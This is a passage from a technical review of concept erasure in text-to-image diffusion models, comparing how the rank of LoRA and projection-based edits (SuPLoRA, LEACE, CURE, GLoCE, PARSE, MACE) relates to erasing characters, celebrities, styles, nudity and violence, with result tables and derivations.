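If the rows of A are orthonormal, AᵀA projects onto the r directions they span. SuPLoRA therefore takes the step full fine-tuning would take, restricted to r input directions, so a higher rank lets the edit use more directions.

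The table gives their sweep. The second column is the average percentage of pictures in which a classifier still recognized the erased concept.

| Rank | Erased concepts still recognized (%) | Parent concepts (CLIP score) | Information captured (%) | Adapter size (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.780 | 25.43 | 89.79 | 2.85 |
| 3 | 5.720 | 26.10 | 98.01 | 4.98 |
| 5 | 5.830 | 26.21 | 98.53 | 7.11 |
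| 7 | 6.665 | 26.18 | 98.75 | 9.25 |
| 9 | 6.660 | 26.20 | 98.85 | 11.38 |

Erasure doesn't improve with rank. It is slightly worse at ranks 7 and 9, but the difference is small. Tu and colleagues generated eight pictures for each erased concept, so if the average covers the 30 objects and 30 celebrities, the gap between 5.72% and 6.67% is about five pictures out of 480.

The parent concepts benefit from a higher rank, with a CLIP score that rises between ranks 1 and 3 and then levels off. Tu and colleagues use the percentages in the fourth column to argue that one direction captures too little of the information in the space orthogonal to the parent, while three or five capture nearly all of it. These percentages are presumably weighted toward directions in which the data vary a lot, because they can't be shares of the space's dimensions. Text embeddings have 768 dimensions, so the space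 orthogonal to a few embeddings has hundreds, and a single direction would be a tiny fraction of it.

Even so, the explanation is puzzling, because if A is orthogonal to the parent, the adapter leaves the parent unchanged at both rank 1 and rank 5. One possible answer is that the paper uses r for both the adapter's rank and the number of parent directions the method protects. If both changed together in the sweep, parents may have done better at rank 3 because SuPLoRA was protecting more parent directions, and the extra room for the edit may not have mattered.

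On either reading, the rank is not the size of the erased concepts. At rank 1, a single adapter with one input direction per matrix covers 30 celebrities. The algebra of rank-one updates shows how this can work. If the embeddings c₁, …, c_k are linearly independent, there is always a vector v with

$$v^{\top}c_i=1\quad\text{for every } i,$$

and the update uvᵀ then adds the same vector u to the output for every name. If u pushes the picture towards an anonymous face, one rank-one update can hide all k people, although their embeddings span k dimensions. SuPLoRA has less control than this, because A is fixed and each name gets a different multiple of the push. A final least-squares step, taken from MACE, also merges the adapters of all the groups, so the finished update can have a rank as high as the sum of theirs.

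In a second experiment in the same paper, Tu and colleagues tested whether the input directions matter. They compared SuPLoRA with an ordinary LoRA, a LoRA whose A was random and fixed, and a version that started from the orthogonal A but kept training it.

| Version | Erased celebrities recognized (%) | Erased objects recognized (%) | Retained celebrities recognized (%) | Retained objects recognized (%) | Parent concepts (CLIP score) |
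|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 4.16 | 2.41 | 79.12 | 56.50 | 25.19 |
| Random A, fixed | 5.42 | 2.16 | 81.12 | 59.87 | 26.08 |
| Orthogonal A, then trained | 4.16 | 2.33 | 79.83 | 57.01 | 25.22 |
| Orthogonal A, fixed (SuPLoRA) | 5.41 | 2.08 | 83.38 | 61.50 | 26.21 |

All four versions erase about equally well, including the one with random input directions, which were unrelated to birds or celebrities. A random direction overlaps somewhat with almost any embedding, and training can adjust B until that overlap produces a useful change in the output. This is good evidence that the row vectors of a successful erasing edit need not point along the concept, and that their number need not match the concept's number of dimensions.

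Fixing a random A also provides most of the protection. It raises the parent score by 0.89 over ordinary LoRA, and choosing the orthogonal directions adds another 0.13. Tu and colleagues suggest that an edit with fewer trainable parameters is less able to interfere with other concepts. The orthogonal directions help more with retained celebrities and objects.

### A broad category

Mickey Mouse is a narrow target, so a rank sweep on him can't show whether a category like violence needs more directions. In *Gaussian Core LoRA*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied seven such categories on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They built 1,000 prompts for each category and grouped them by their text features. A statistical criterion that balances fit against the number of groups gave three groups for hate, four for sexual content and five for violence.

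They then tested whether the groups need different edits. For every prompt, they computed the gradient of the erasing loss with respect to the LoRA weights, which gives the weight change that prompt alone would produce. For violence, the average cosine similarity was 0.21 between prompts in the same group and 0.06 between prompts in different groups. For sexual content, the averages were 0.24 and 0.12. Prompts from different groups of violent scenes therefore produce almost unrelated weight changes, which is the most direct sign in any of these studies that a broad category is hard to erase with one direction.

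Their solution is an adapter that changes with the prompt:

$$\Delta W(z)=g(z)\,B\,C(z)\,A .$$

Here z describes the prompt, g is a gate that closes for prompts unlike the target, and C is a small square matrix that recombines the directions of an ordinary LoRA. C is the identity matrix plus a prompt-dependent adjustment of rank at most r_c. In the experiments on unsafe categories, the LoRA has a fixed rank of 8, so the rank of ΔW never exceeds 8, and the sweep varies only r_c.

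| Rank of the adjustment | Violence: unsafe pictures (%) | MS-COCO (FID) | MS-COCO (CLIP score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3 | 20.9 | 27.7 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 21.7 | 27.5 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 23.2 | 27.1 |

Unlike the Mickey sweep, this one shows a trend, with both erasure and damage increasing at each step. The rate for the unedited model was 39.5%. A higher rank may simply have made the edit stronger. Gong and colleagues partly guard against this by scaling the adjustment to nearly the same total size at every rank, but training also changes A and B, so the whole update may still have grown. The evidence is also thin, since each rate comes from 400 pictures and the drop from 8.3% to 5.5% is a difference of about 11 pictures.

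Using an ordinary fixed LoRA instead of the full method made a larger difference. The fixed LoRA left 15.3% of the violence pictures unsafe, nearly three times as many as the full method. For sexual content, it left 4.8% unsafe, compared with 0.0% for the full method. If the fixed LoRA also had rank 8, then adapting the edit to the prompt reduced the number of unsafe pictures without raising the edit's rank.

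Gong and colleagues explain the result as averaging. Suppose that each prompt has an ideal matrix C*, and that the loss grows with the squared distance from it. The best fixed choice is then the mean of all the ideal matrices, and the loss that remains is their variance:

$$E=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C^*-\mathbb{E}[C^*]\rVert_F^2 .$$

When the groups need different matrices, part of this variance lies between the groups, and no fixed choice can remove it.

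The argument assumes a LoRA with eight fixed directions. A fixed LoRA of rank 32 might have enough directions for all five groups, since even a fixed matrix produces different outputs for different inputs. Testing one would help distinguish the claim that violence needs more directions from the claim that it needs an edit that changes with the prompt, which the present results do not do.

The adjustment ranks for the other categories don't help to settle it. Gong and colleagues assigned rank 2 to hate and harassment, rank 4 to four other categories and rank 6 to violence, based on the number of prompt groups and how evenly the prompts were spread among them. Those ranks follow from how the text was clustered and are not the lowest ranks that worked.

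### The sweeps compared

*UnHype* (2026) varies the LoRA rank for ordinary objects. A second network, guided by CLIP, generates the LoRA weights. The targets were the ten classes of Imagenette, which are easily recognized objects such as golf balls and churches. Results were stable across the tested ranks.

| Study | Target | What varied | Erasure, lowest to highest rank | Damage, lowest to highest rank |
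|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Mickey Mouse, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Rank in each layer, 1 to 8 | Target CLIP score 63.04 to 62.01 | Snoopy FID 31.28 to 32.04 |
| Tu and colleagues | Objects, celebrities and nudity together, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Adapter rank, 1 to 9 | Still recognized 5.78% to 6.66% | Parent CLIP score 25.43 to 26.20 (higher is better) |
| Gong and colleagues, Gaussian Core LoRA | Violence, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Rank of the prompt-dependent part, 2 to 6 | Unsafe pictures 8.3% to 5.5% | MS-COCO FID 20.9 to 23.2 |
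| *UnHype* | Ten Imagenette classes | LoRA rank | Stable, with the lowest total accuracy (0.04) at rank 9 | MS-COCO CLIP score about 30.6 throughout |

Raising the rank did little or nothing to improve erasure of a cartoon character or of named objects and people. For violence, more rank in the prompt-dependent part may have helped. These results and the gradient measurements are consistent with broad concepts needing more directions than narrow ones, but the studies also differ in method and in what they varied, so breadth may not explain the different results. A better test would erase Mickey, a painting style and violence with the same method, at the same ranks and on the same model.

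None of the four sweeps shows that an edit needs a rank above 1. The Mickey and SuPLoRA sweeps start at rank 1, where the edit already works. The Gaussian Core LoRA sweep does not test rank 1, because its basic update has rank 8 throughout.

Rank sweeps on language models give different results. *LUNE* (2025) trained LoRA adapters at ranks from 2 to 32 to make language models forget selected information. Both forgetting and the models' general usefulness improved with rank, mostly between 2 and 16. *Recover-to-Forget* (2025) tested ranks 2 to 16 and found that most of the improvement in forgetting came by rank 8 to 12, with the steepest gains on the larger datasets. This may be because forgetting a large collection of text involves many separate associations, whereas an image edit can often succeed by disrupting the response to one name. If so, the rank an edit needs depends on how many different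 responses it has to change, which may have little to do with how the model represents any one of them.

Many other erasure papers fix the rank. *TRACE* (2025) sets it to 4 or even 1 for each concept "to minimize capacity and interference". *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses rank 32 for five methods, whether they erase nudity or identities. It adds no adapters to the cross-attention layers, to avoid overfitting to particular prompts.

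For nudity alone, researchers have used rank 1 in SPM, four separate rank-1 adapters in MACE, and rank 32 in the preference-based methods. These ranks are design choices, and because the methods use different layers, losses and models, the ranks can't be compared even as upper bounds on the concept's dimensionality.

### Counting whole updates instead of rank

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?*, limited the number of directions in another sense. In weight-space programming, a language model writes a program that constructs changes to another network's weights. Gao and colleagues drew 24 attribute edits, such as turning cats green, at random from the 104 test edits for TIME and applied the method to them on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

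For each edit, the program returns up to eight candidate updates D₁, D₂ and so on. Each covers all the key and value matrices. A separate fitting procedure discards candidates that nearly duplicate earlier ones, keeps at most four, and searches for the best amount of each:

$$\Delta W=\gamma_1D_1+\gamma_2D_2+\gamma_3D_3+\gamma_4D_4 .$$

Each D is a direction only in the sense that a slider is one, so it can have any rank. For the green cat, a program written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra returned four directions. Two changed the response to the noun, one in the value matrices and the other in the key matrices. The other two did the same for the surrounding tokens, using data that the program had reduced to rank 32. Either of these last two can therefore have rank 32 in every matrix it changes, so combining the four directions doesn't make a rank-four edit.

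The main comparisons keep the limit at four directions, so they show that the way the directions are constructed can matter, but not how many directions help. Gao and colleagues wrote new prompts that placed each subject in a fresh scene, and a vision-language model judged whether the subject was present and the whole picture matched the description. Astra's first programs succeeded in 37.7% of pictures. A hand-written extension of TIME, with directions for four groups of layers and the same fitting procedure, succeeded in 27.7%. The unedited model succeeded in only 40.4%, even when the prompt named the new attribute outright.

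That ten-point gain came from an exploratory comparison. Gao and colleagues' preregistered main method, which used programs that Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote after seeing test results, did no better than the hand-written baseline.

Another of their controls comes closer to testing the number of directions. This random search kept the best of 24 randomly drawn conventional closed-form edits, each with a single strength. It succeeded in 32.0% of pictures on the fresh scenes, more than the baseline with four fitted amounts. On TIME's own test prompts for related wordings, it succeeded in 43.5%, compared with 48.3% for the baseline. The baseline's three extra adjustable numbers brought no consistent gain, though the two methods differ in other ways too.

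The choice of measure had a larger effect. A common CLIP-based test counts an edit as successful if the picture is closer to the new description than to the old one. On this test, the hand-written baseline beat TIME by 26.0 points on the fresh scenes, but there was no detectable difference between them when a vision-language model judged the pictures. Rewriting Astra's programs raised the CLIP result by 6.2 points but lowered the judged success rate by 9.7 points. The subject had disappeared from some pictures that the CLIP test counted as successes. The Mickey sweep and the parent scores for SuPLoRA also use CLIP, so repeating them with direct questions about what is in the pictures could change the shape of both curves.

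## Edits that project out a measured subspace

A rank sweep tries an edit at several ranks. Researchers can instead collect vectors that carry a concept, measure which directions those vectors occupy, and remove those directions. Because the rank then depends partly on the data, these edits seem the most likely to link an edit's rank to the number of dimensions a concept has.

### Choosing how many directions to remove

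Suppose an engineer collects the text embeddings of many phrasings of a concept and stacks them as the rows of a matrix. The singular value decomposition of that matrix gives a set of directions at right angles to one another, each with a singular value. The square of the singular value is the total squared length of the embeddings along that direction. The engineer keeps the k directions with the largest values as the columns of a matrix V and replaces the weights W with

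$$W' = W(I - VV^\top).$$

The product VVᵀx is the part of an embedding x that lies along the chosen directions, so the edited layer outputs what the original layer would output for x with that part removed. The weight update is −WVVᵀ, which has rank at most k.

For example, suppose four phrasings have the embeddings (4, 2, 0), (4, −2, 0), (4, 0, 1) and (4, 0, −1). Their singular directions are the three coordinate axes.

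| Direction | Singular value | Share of total squared length (%) | Running total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First axis | 8.00 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| Second axis | 2.83 | 10.8 | 97.3 |
| Third axis | 1.41 | 2.7 | 100.0 |

One way to choose k is to keep just enough directions to cover a certain share of the total. For the same four vectors, a threshold of 80% gives k = 1, 95% gives k = 2, and 99% gives k = 3, so the rank depends on the threshold the engineer picks.

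The largest direction may also have little to do with the concept. Here it is the direction of the average embedding, (4, 0, 0). If every prompt's embedding has a first coordinate near 4, whatever its subject, the rank-one edit removes something common to all prompts. Subtracting the average first leaves only the second and third axes, with 80% and 20% of the remaining total. Even then, a singular value measures how much the embeddings vary along a direction, which can differ from how much the model depends on it.

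### Why one direction can hide a label

The number of directions an edit must remove is known exactly when the test for a concept is a linear classifier, which scores a vector x by a weighted sum of its coordinates plus a constant. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest change to a network's vectors that prevents any linear classifier from predicting a label from them. Let the label z be 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average vectors in the two cases.

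"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the two classes have the same average vector. The "if" direction has a short proof. With a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, a classifier's average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. If both classes have the same average vector, they also have the same average score, so the classifier can do no better than giving that score every time.

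Equal averages also mean zero covariance between x and z, because

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,z)=p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0),$$

where p is the share of vectors with the concept. An edit that hides the label must remove every direction in this covariance, so the number of directions it removes is the covariance's rank. For a yes-or-no label there is only one, the difference δ = μ₁ − μ₀. For a label with m categories there are at most m − 1. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) spells out the yes-or-no case, in which LEACE removes one direction, or none if the averages already agree.

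If the covariance matrix Σ of x is invertible and μ is the overall average, LEACE's formula for a yes-or-no label simplifies to

$$x\;\mapsto\; x-\delta\,\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

This edit maps μ₁ and μ₀ to the same vector. The matrix that multiplies x − μ is a column times a row, as in UCE's update for a single name. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other linear edit of this kind hides the label with a smaller average squared change.

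The result holds however many dimensions the concept has. Suppose a network has a separate direction for each of 100 equally common dog breeds, so that a poodle has a 1 in the first coordinate and zeros in the rest, a beagle has a 1 in the second, and so on. Anything that isn't a dog has zeros in all 100. Dogs then occupy 100 dimensions, but the average dog has 0.01 in every coordinate, so δ is a single direction with equal entries. After LEACE removes it, a poodle's first coordinate is still about 0.99. A nonlinear classifier that checks for any large coordinate would still detect every dog, and a linear classifier could still pick out poodles.

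A linear rule that checks only for poodles would even identify a few dogs. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns convex losses, not the number of correct answers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks pairs of examples.

LEACE's rank of one therefore follows from the label having two values, and would be the same for "Mickey Mouse or not" and "violent or not". An image generator is nonlinear, so it may still be able to use the information LEACE leaves behind. Belrose and colleagues point to evidence that networks encode features in linear subspaces, which suggests that linear erasure may often be enough. In their experiments on language models, they applied LEACE at every layer, which would remove one direction per layer for a yes-or-no label.

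### Weighting directions instead of cutting them off

Das Biswas, Roy and Roy (2025), in *CURE*, avoid choosing k. They decompose the target's token embeddings and give every direction a weight between zero and one. If rᵢ is the share of the total squared length along direction i, its weight is

$$f(r_i;\alpha)=\frac{\alpha r_i}{(\alpha-1)r_i+1}.$$

At α = 1 the weights equal the shares, and as α grows every weight approaches one. In the small example, the three axes have weights of 0.93, 0.20 and 0.05 at α = 2, and 0.97, 0.38 and 0.12 at α = 5.

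The weighted directions of the target form a matrix P_f, and those of the retained concepts form P_r in the same way. CURE then changes the key and value weights to

$$W'=W\,(I-P_f+P_fP_r).$$

The last term restores what the target shares with the retained concepts. Although α works like a soft version of k, it doesn't change the maximum rank. Every direction with a nonzero singular value has some weight at any α above zero, so the number of independent embeddings the engineer collected limits the rank.

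Das Biswas and colleagues used α = 2 for objects, people and styles, and α = 5 for nudity, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They illustrate the effect of α with heat maps of the projection for "cassette player", but these don't show how erasure changes with α. Their main results can be compared with those of UCE, whose update for a single name has rank one.

| Test | Unedited model | UCE | CURE |
|---|---|---|---|
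| Ten objects: still recognized (%) | 78.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Ten objects: other classes recognized (%) | 78.2 | 79.8 | 79.6 |
| Van Gogh: style still recognized (%) | 95 | 95 | 30 |
| Van Gogh: other artists recognized (%) | 95 | 98 | 94 |
| Nudity: exposed body parts detected | 646 | 126 | 11 |

For objects, a rank-one edit left almost nothing for extra directions to remove. CURE's advantage is much larger for style and nudity, perhaps because those concepts appear in more of the prompt's embeddings. But CURE also differs from UCE in deleting the target's directions rather than redirecting one embedding to a substitute, and this difference alone could explain the results. The style test also used only 20 prompts per artist.

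### What the target shares with other concepts

Deleting a direction can damage other concepts that depend on it. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* bases its method, CARE, on the argument that a target's raw direction mixes the target's identity with structure that other concepts share.

Suppose the first coordinate of a value vector stands for "animal", the second for features specific to dogs, and the third for features specific to cats. Let a dog be (3, 1, 0) and a cat (3, 0, 1). The cosine similarity between them is 0.9. Projecting out the dog vector turns the cat into (0.3, −0.9, 1), which has lost nine tenths of its "animal" part. The edit has rank one, but most of what it removes from the cat isn't specific to dogs.

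CARE corrects the direction with Σ⁻¹, the inverse of its matrix of retained concepts. This changes where the direction points but still leaves a single direction. If the retained concepts are mostly animals, Σ is large along the first axis. When Σ is 10 along that axis and 1 along the others, the corrected direction is (0.3, 1, 0), and its similarity to the cat is only 0.27.

LEACE's formula makes two corrections of this kind. The difference μ₁ − μ₀ cancels what vectors with and without the concept share on average, and Σ⁻¹ reduces the response along directions where all the vectors vary a lot. CURE's P_fP_r term has the same purpose, and *HOSE* (2026) keeps its whole weight update orthogonal to the retained concepts.

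### Directions in the image features

Text embeddings describe the words of a prompt, but a prompt can evoke a concept without naming it. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore measures the target concept in each layer's cross-attention activations during generation, then uses the resulting subspaces in a closed-form weight edit.

Lee, Lim and Chun (2025), in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, also measure activations, but they edit them directly. They generated 32 pictures for each of several concepts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and recorded the 640 numbers at each image position in one layer. These features had only a few large singular values.

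This comes closer to measuring concept dimensionality than the rank of any edit does, because it uses the features from which the model builds the picture. However, pictures of a singer also contain clothes, a background and a face like other faces, so their features don't represent only the singer. The singular values fell off steeply for all kinds of concepts, so the drop may be a property of the layer rather than the concept. Comparing the target's features with those of unrelated pictures would help to separate the effect of the concept from that of the layer.

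Their method, GLoCE, passes the features at each image position through a gate. Where the gate is fully open, the feature vector x becomes Px + b, with

$$P=\eta\,V_{\mathrm{map}}V_{\mathrm{map}}^\top\,(I-V_{\mathrm{tar}}V_{\mathrm{tar}}^\top),\qquad b=\eta\,\mu_{\mathrm{map}}-P\mu_{\mathrm{tar}}.$$

The columns of V_tar are the target's main directions, and those of V_map are the replacement's, such as another celebrity's. The two μ's are the average features of the target and the replacement, and η sets the strength. Lee and colleagues derive the formula from LEACE, but they replace the yes-or-no label with the target's main components, so the covariance has as many directions as they choose to keep.

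For celebrities, GLoCE keeps 16 target directions and two replacement directions. The rank of P is then at most two, which is why the method is called low-rank. But the change to the features, P − I, has rank at least 638 in a layer with 640 numbers per position, because the edit replaces nearly everything at the positions where it applies. GLoCE can leave the rest of the picture alone because its gate stays closed there.

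The gate measures how far a feature vector extends along one or more further directions, which Lee and colleagues compute after subtracting the average for "a celebrity". It opens when this measurement exceeds a threshold based on similar celebrities who should be retained. Lee and colleagues varied the number of directions for all three sets while erasing 50 celebrities. Each of their 600 prompts paired an erased celebrity with a retained one.

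| What varied | Number of directions | Erased celebrities recognized (%) | Retained celebrities recognized (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement directions | 1 | 1.17 | 93.50 |
| | 2 | 1.17 | 95.17 |
| | 16 | 1.67 | 95.83 |
| Target directions | 4 | 2.33 | 94.50 |
| | 16 | 1.17 | 95.17 |
| | 64 | 1.16 | 95.33 |
| Gate directions | 1 | 1.17 | 95.17 |
| | 4 | 5.50 | 97.33 |
| | 16 | 14.83 | 98.83 |

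Erasure stops improving at 16 target directions, but that number is weak evidence of a celebrity's dimensionality. The results for 4 and 16 directions differ by about seven pictures. P keeps only two replacement directions, so removing a target direction matters only to the extent that it overlaps with those two. Leaving out V_tar raised recognition of the erased celebrities only from 1.17% to 2.17%.

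The gate has a much larger effect. Without it, recognition of the retained celebrities fell from 95.17% to 74.83%. The gate also works best with a single direction, because adding more increases the scores of similar celebrities as well as the target's, which raises the threshold and lets more of the target through. One direction may be enough to tell Elon Musk from other celebrities in these features, just as one direction is enough in LEACE to separate the averages of two groups, but drawing Musk could require many more.

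### Adding directions when the concept returns

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) introduces PARSE, a method that adds directions only when the existing ones are not enough. To find tokens related to the target, Saha and colleagues calculate how each token in the text encoder's vocabulary changes the model's noise prediction compared with an empty prompt. They keep tokens whose effect resembles the target's and which produce images that CLIP classifies as showing the target. The value vectors of these tokens, minus any part along retained directions, form the columns of a matrix E. PARSE then multiplies every value vector by I − EEᵀ.

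The paper defines the retained set as the rest of the vocabulary, about 40,000 tokens on average. In any one layer, the value vectors of these tokens can span at most 768 dimensions, the length of a text embedding. Under this definition, the retained directions would almost certainly fill the available space, and E would be empty. The implementation presumably uses only the main retained directions, so the actual rank is hard to infer.

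The next stage tests the edited model with textual inversion, which trains a new text embedding until the model reproduces a set of example pictures. If the new embedding brings the target back, Saha and colleagues take its value vector and subtract the components along E and the retained directions. If more than 0.6 of the vector's length remains, they add the remainder to E. They repeat the search at most five times, adding at most one direction each time.

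The table gives the share of attempts that still produced the target, with and without this stage. In the embedding search, an attacker optimizes a text embedding to recover the target.

| Target | Direct prompts, without added directions (%) | With (%) | Embedding search, without added directions (%) | With (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 2.09 | 2.09 | 24.00 | 3.41 |
| Van Gogh's style | 3.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 | 6.02 |
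| Garbage truck | 4.00 | 0.00 | 13.00 | 8.58 |

With ordinary prompts, projecting out the extra directions makes no difference for nudity and only a small one for the other two targets. It helps much more against the embedding search for nudity, but this attack closely resembles the procedure PARSE uses to find new directions. The damage to images from ordinary captions hardly changed, as FID fell from 14.70 to 14.24 for nudity and rose by at most 0.04 for the other targets.

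So the number of directions PARSE needs depends on how hard someone tries to recover the concept. Saha and colleagues also caution that a linear projection in value space doesn't imply that concepts are linear throughout the model.

PARSE edits activations, but its projection is the same for every prompt. Replacing the value matrix W_V with (I − EEᵀ)W_V would therefore produce the same values, and the rank of this weight update is at most the number of columns in E. GLoCE has no equivalent weight update, because its gate depends on the features at each position.

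### Narrow and broad concepts

If the rank of these edits tracked the size of a concept, broad categories should need more directions than single characters or objects. Some results fit this expectation, including PARSE's on nudity and CURE's on unsafe content. Das Biswas and colleagues tested CURE on seven categories of unsafe content, erasing eleven terms such as "violence", "blood" and "suicide". At α = 5, the share of unsafe images fell from 54.5% to 7.6% for sexual content, but only from 40.1% to 13.1% for violence and from 42.1% to 15.3% for shocking images. Words may cover the many forms of violence less completely than they cover nudity.

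Gong and colleagues found almost unrelated weight changes for different groups of violent prompts, which suggests the same conclusion. Prototype-guided concept erasure (PGCE), a 2026 method for erasing broad concepts, uses concept prototypes to suppress broad and complex unsafe content during generation, according to *Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). PGCE leaves the weights unchanged, so the number of prototypes would not be the rank of a weight update.

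The methods also differ in what they edit and in how they set the number of directions.

| Method | What it edits | How it sets the number of directions |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | Key and value weights | Weights all the target's directions, with a larger α for nudity |
| GLoCE | Activations, through a gate | Removes 16 for each celebrity or nudity keyword, 1 for each style |
| PARSE | Activations (value vectors) | Starts from related tokens and adds up to 5 |
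| CARE | Activations (value vectors) | Corrects the target's own direction |
| PGCE | The generation process, without changing weights | Uses concept prototypes |

The numbers of directions GLoCE uses have no simple relation to how broad a concept is. Lee and colleagues use the same numbers for one nudity keyword as for one celebrity, and they cover nudity as a whole with 12 keywords. This reduced detections of exposed body parts from 743 to 8. For artistic styles, which affect the whole picture, they use a single direction of each kind.

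Zhou and colleagues propose that broad concepts may also be harder to remove because they are encoded in a different part of the prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, setting the value vectors of the content words to zero removed Snoopy, but zeroing those of the end markers was more effective for nudity. Each CLIP token embedding reflects only the prompt up to that token, so a meaning that comes from the whole prompt builds up towards the end. In FLUX, where the T5 text encoder lets every token draw on all the others, neither change worked reliably.

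For models with a CLIP encoder, Zhou and colleagues represent a named character by the embedding of the last word in its name, and nudity by an average of the embeddings from the last word to the end marker. Both representations supply one target direction per layer, so their method uses no more directions for nudity than for a character.

Very narrow concepts can also be hard to erase. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested GLoCE on single flower species and dog breeds. After erasure, camellias were still recognizable in 92% of pictures and Chesapeake Bay retrievers in 84%, although GLoCE had erased celebrities almost completely. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only 25 pictures per target, but the failure rates are too high to be chance. Similar flowers and dogs may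 have raised the threshold of GLoCE's gate too far for it to open.

Shi and colleagues' own method removes a target subspace with CURE's weighting and adds back part of a subspace measured from neighbouring concepts. It then suppresses attention to the target and erases features wherever traces remain. The method left 12% of camellias and 16% of retrievers recognizable, and preserved other flowers and dog breeds better than GLoCE did. The later steps may account for much of the gain. A camellia is a much narrower concept than nudity, and it was probably hard to erase because it is close to other flowers.

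## Erasing many concepts at once

Most of the edits described so far remove a single concept, but a company that wants to respect the wishes of a hundred artists needs one model that can't imitate any of them. As the number of targets grows, the rank of the update usually grows too, and so does the damage to other concepts. This suggests that the higher rank causes the damage, which can be tested using experiments with up to 100 targets, nearly all on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

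### How rank and interference grow

The sum of q edits of rank r has rank at most qr, and less if the edits share directions. For example, if the rows of 100 rank-one edits all lie in the same 30-dimensional subspace, their sum has rank at most 30. The size of the matrix also limits the rank of an update to a key or value matrix, to at most 768, the length of a text embedding, and to at most 320 in layers with an output width of 320.

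Interference between edits can grow much faster than rank. Suppose that q edits all push the output along the same column u, towards an anonymous face, and that the row of each edit is its target's embedding, scaled to length one. If every pair of celebrities has a cosine similarity of ρ, adding the edits together moves the output for a target and for a retained celebrity by

$$\big(1+(q-1)\rho\big)\,u \qquad\text{and}\qquad q\rho\,u .$$

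With 100 targets and ρ = 0.5, each target shifts by 50.5u and the retained celebrity by 50u. The combined edit is far too strong and shifts both almost equally. If ρ were zero, each target would shift by exactly u and the retained celebrity would not move. The combined edit has rank one in both cases because all the individual edits share a column.

Real edits have different columns, so some of the unwanted shifts cancel. If the shifts pointed in unrelated directions, 100 edits would move a retained concept only about ten times as far as one edit.

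### A hundred artists

Lu and colleagues erased 100 artists' styles at once and tested the models on those artists, on 100 artists whose styles were meant to be kept, and on ordinary MS-COCO captions. The table gives CLIP scores, which should be low for the erased artists and high elsewhere, and FID on the MS-COCO captions, which should be low.

| Method | Erased artists (CLIP) | Retained artists (CLIP) | Captions (CLIP) | Captions (FID) |
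|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 29.63 | 28.90 | 31.34 | 14.04 |
| MACE | 22.59 | 28.58 | 29.51 | 12.71 |
| UCE | 21.31 | 25.70 | 19.17 | 77.72 |
| ESD-x | 20.89 | 21.21 | 29.52 | 15.19 |
| ESD-u | 19.66 | 19.55 | 27.76 | 17.07 |

UCE erased the artists slightly more thoroughly than MACE did, but its pictures no longer matched ordinary captions. Both versions of ESD handled captions fairly well but also lost the artists they were meant to keep.

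UCE looks better in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, which reports that it can erase multiple artists while preserving the model's knowledge. The difference may be due to the lists of retained artists. The UCE researchers erased n artists and retained the other 1,000 − n, so erasing 100 would mean retaining 900. Lu and colleagues had only 100 in their retention group. With either list, UCE's update for 100 targets has rank at most 100.

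MACE also protects the embeddings of ordinary caption words, which it takes from MS-COCO by default. That gives it an advantage when the test uses captions from the same dataset, so the gap of 65 FID points partly reflects what each method was set to protect.

*Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduces a method for erasing up to 1,000 styles, reports that UCE had corrupted the model by the time it had erased 500. A UCE update for 500 targets can have full rank in the layers of width 320.

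### How MACE combines 100 adapters

MACE trains a separate rank-one adapter for each target and then combines the adapters. Lu and colleagues tested the method's steps on 100 celebrities, using a face detector to count how often each group remained recognizable.

| Version | Erased celebrities recognized (%) | Retained celebrities recognized (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.48 | 93.88 |
| First stage only (surrounding words) | 67.79 | 85.05 |
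| With adapters, combined by a weighted sum | 0.08 | 32.16 |
| With adapters, combined by closed-form fusion | 18.70 | 61.78 |
| Full method, with training focused on late denoising steps | 4.31 | 84.56 |

The weights in the weighted sum add up to one, so if they were equal, each adapter ran at a hundredth of its trained strength. At that strength, adapters that responded only to their own celebrity would have erased almost nobody. But the sum erased nearly everyone, so the adapters must respond strongly to one another's names, and evidently to the retained names too. The simple model above behaves the same way, since dividing its sum by 100 gives shifts of 0.505 for a target and 0.5 for a retained celebrity.

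Closed-form fusion looks for one matrix that treats each name as that name's own adapter would. Let W′ be the weights after the first stage, ΔWᵢ the adapter for target i, and Eᵢ the embeddings from prompts about that target. Fusion chooses the matrix W* that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{q}\sum_{e\in E_i}\lVert W^*e-(W'+\Delta W_i)e\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{p}\lVert W^*p-W_0p\rVert^2 ,$$

where the vectors p are the retained embeddings. Write each adapter as a column times a row, bᵢdᵢᵀ, and let Aᵢ be the sum of eeᵀ over Eᵢ. The solution is

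$$W^*=W'+\Big[\sum_i b_i\,d_i^\top A_i+\lambda\,(W_0-W')\sum_p pp^\top\Big]N^{-1},\qquad N=\sum_i A_i+\lambda\sum_p pp^\top .$$

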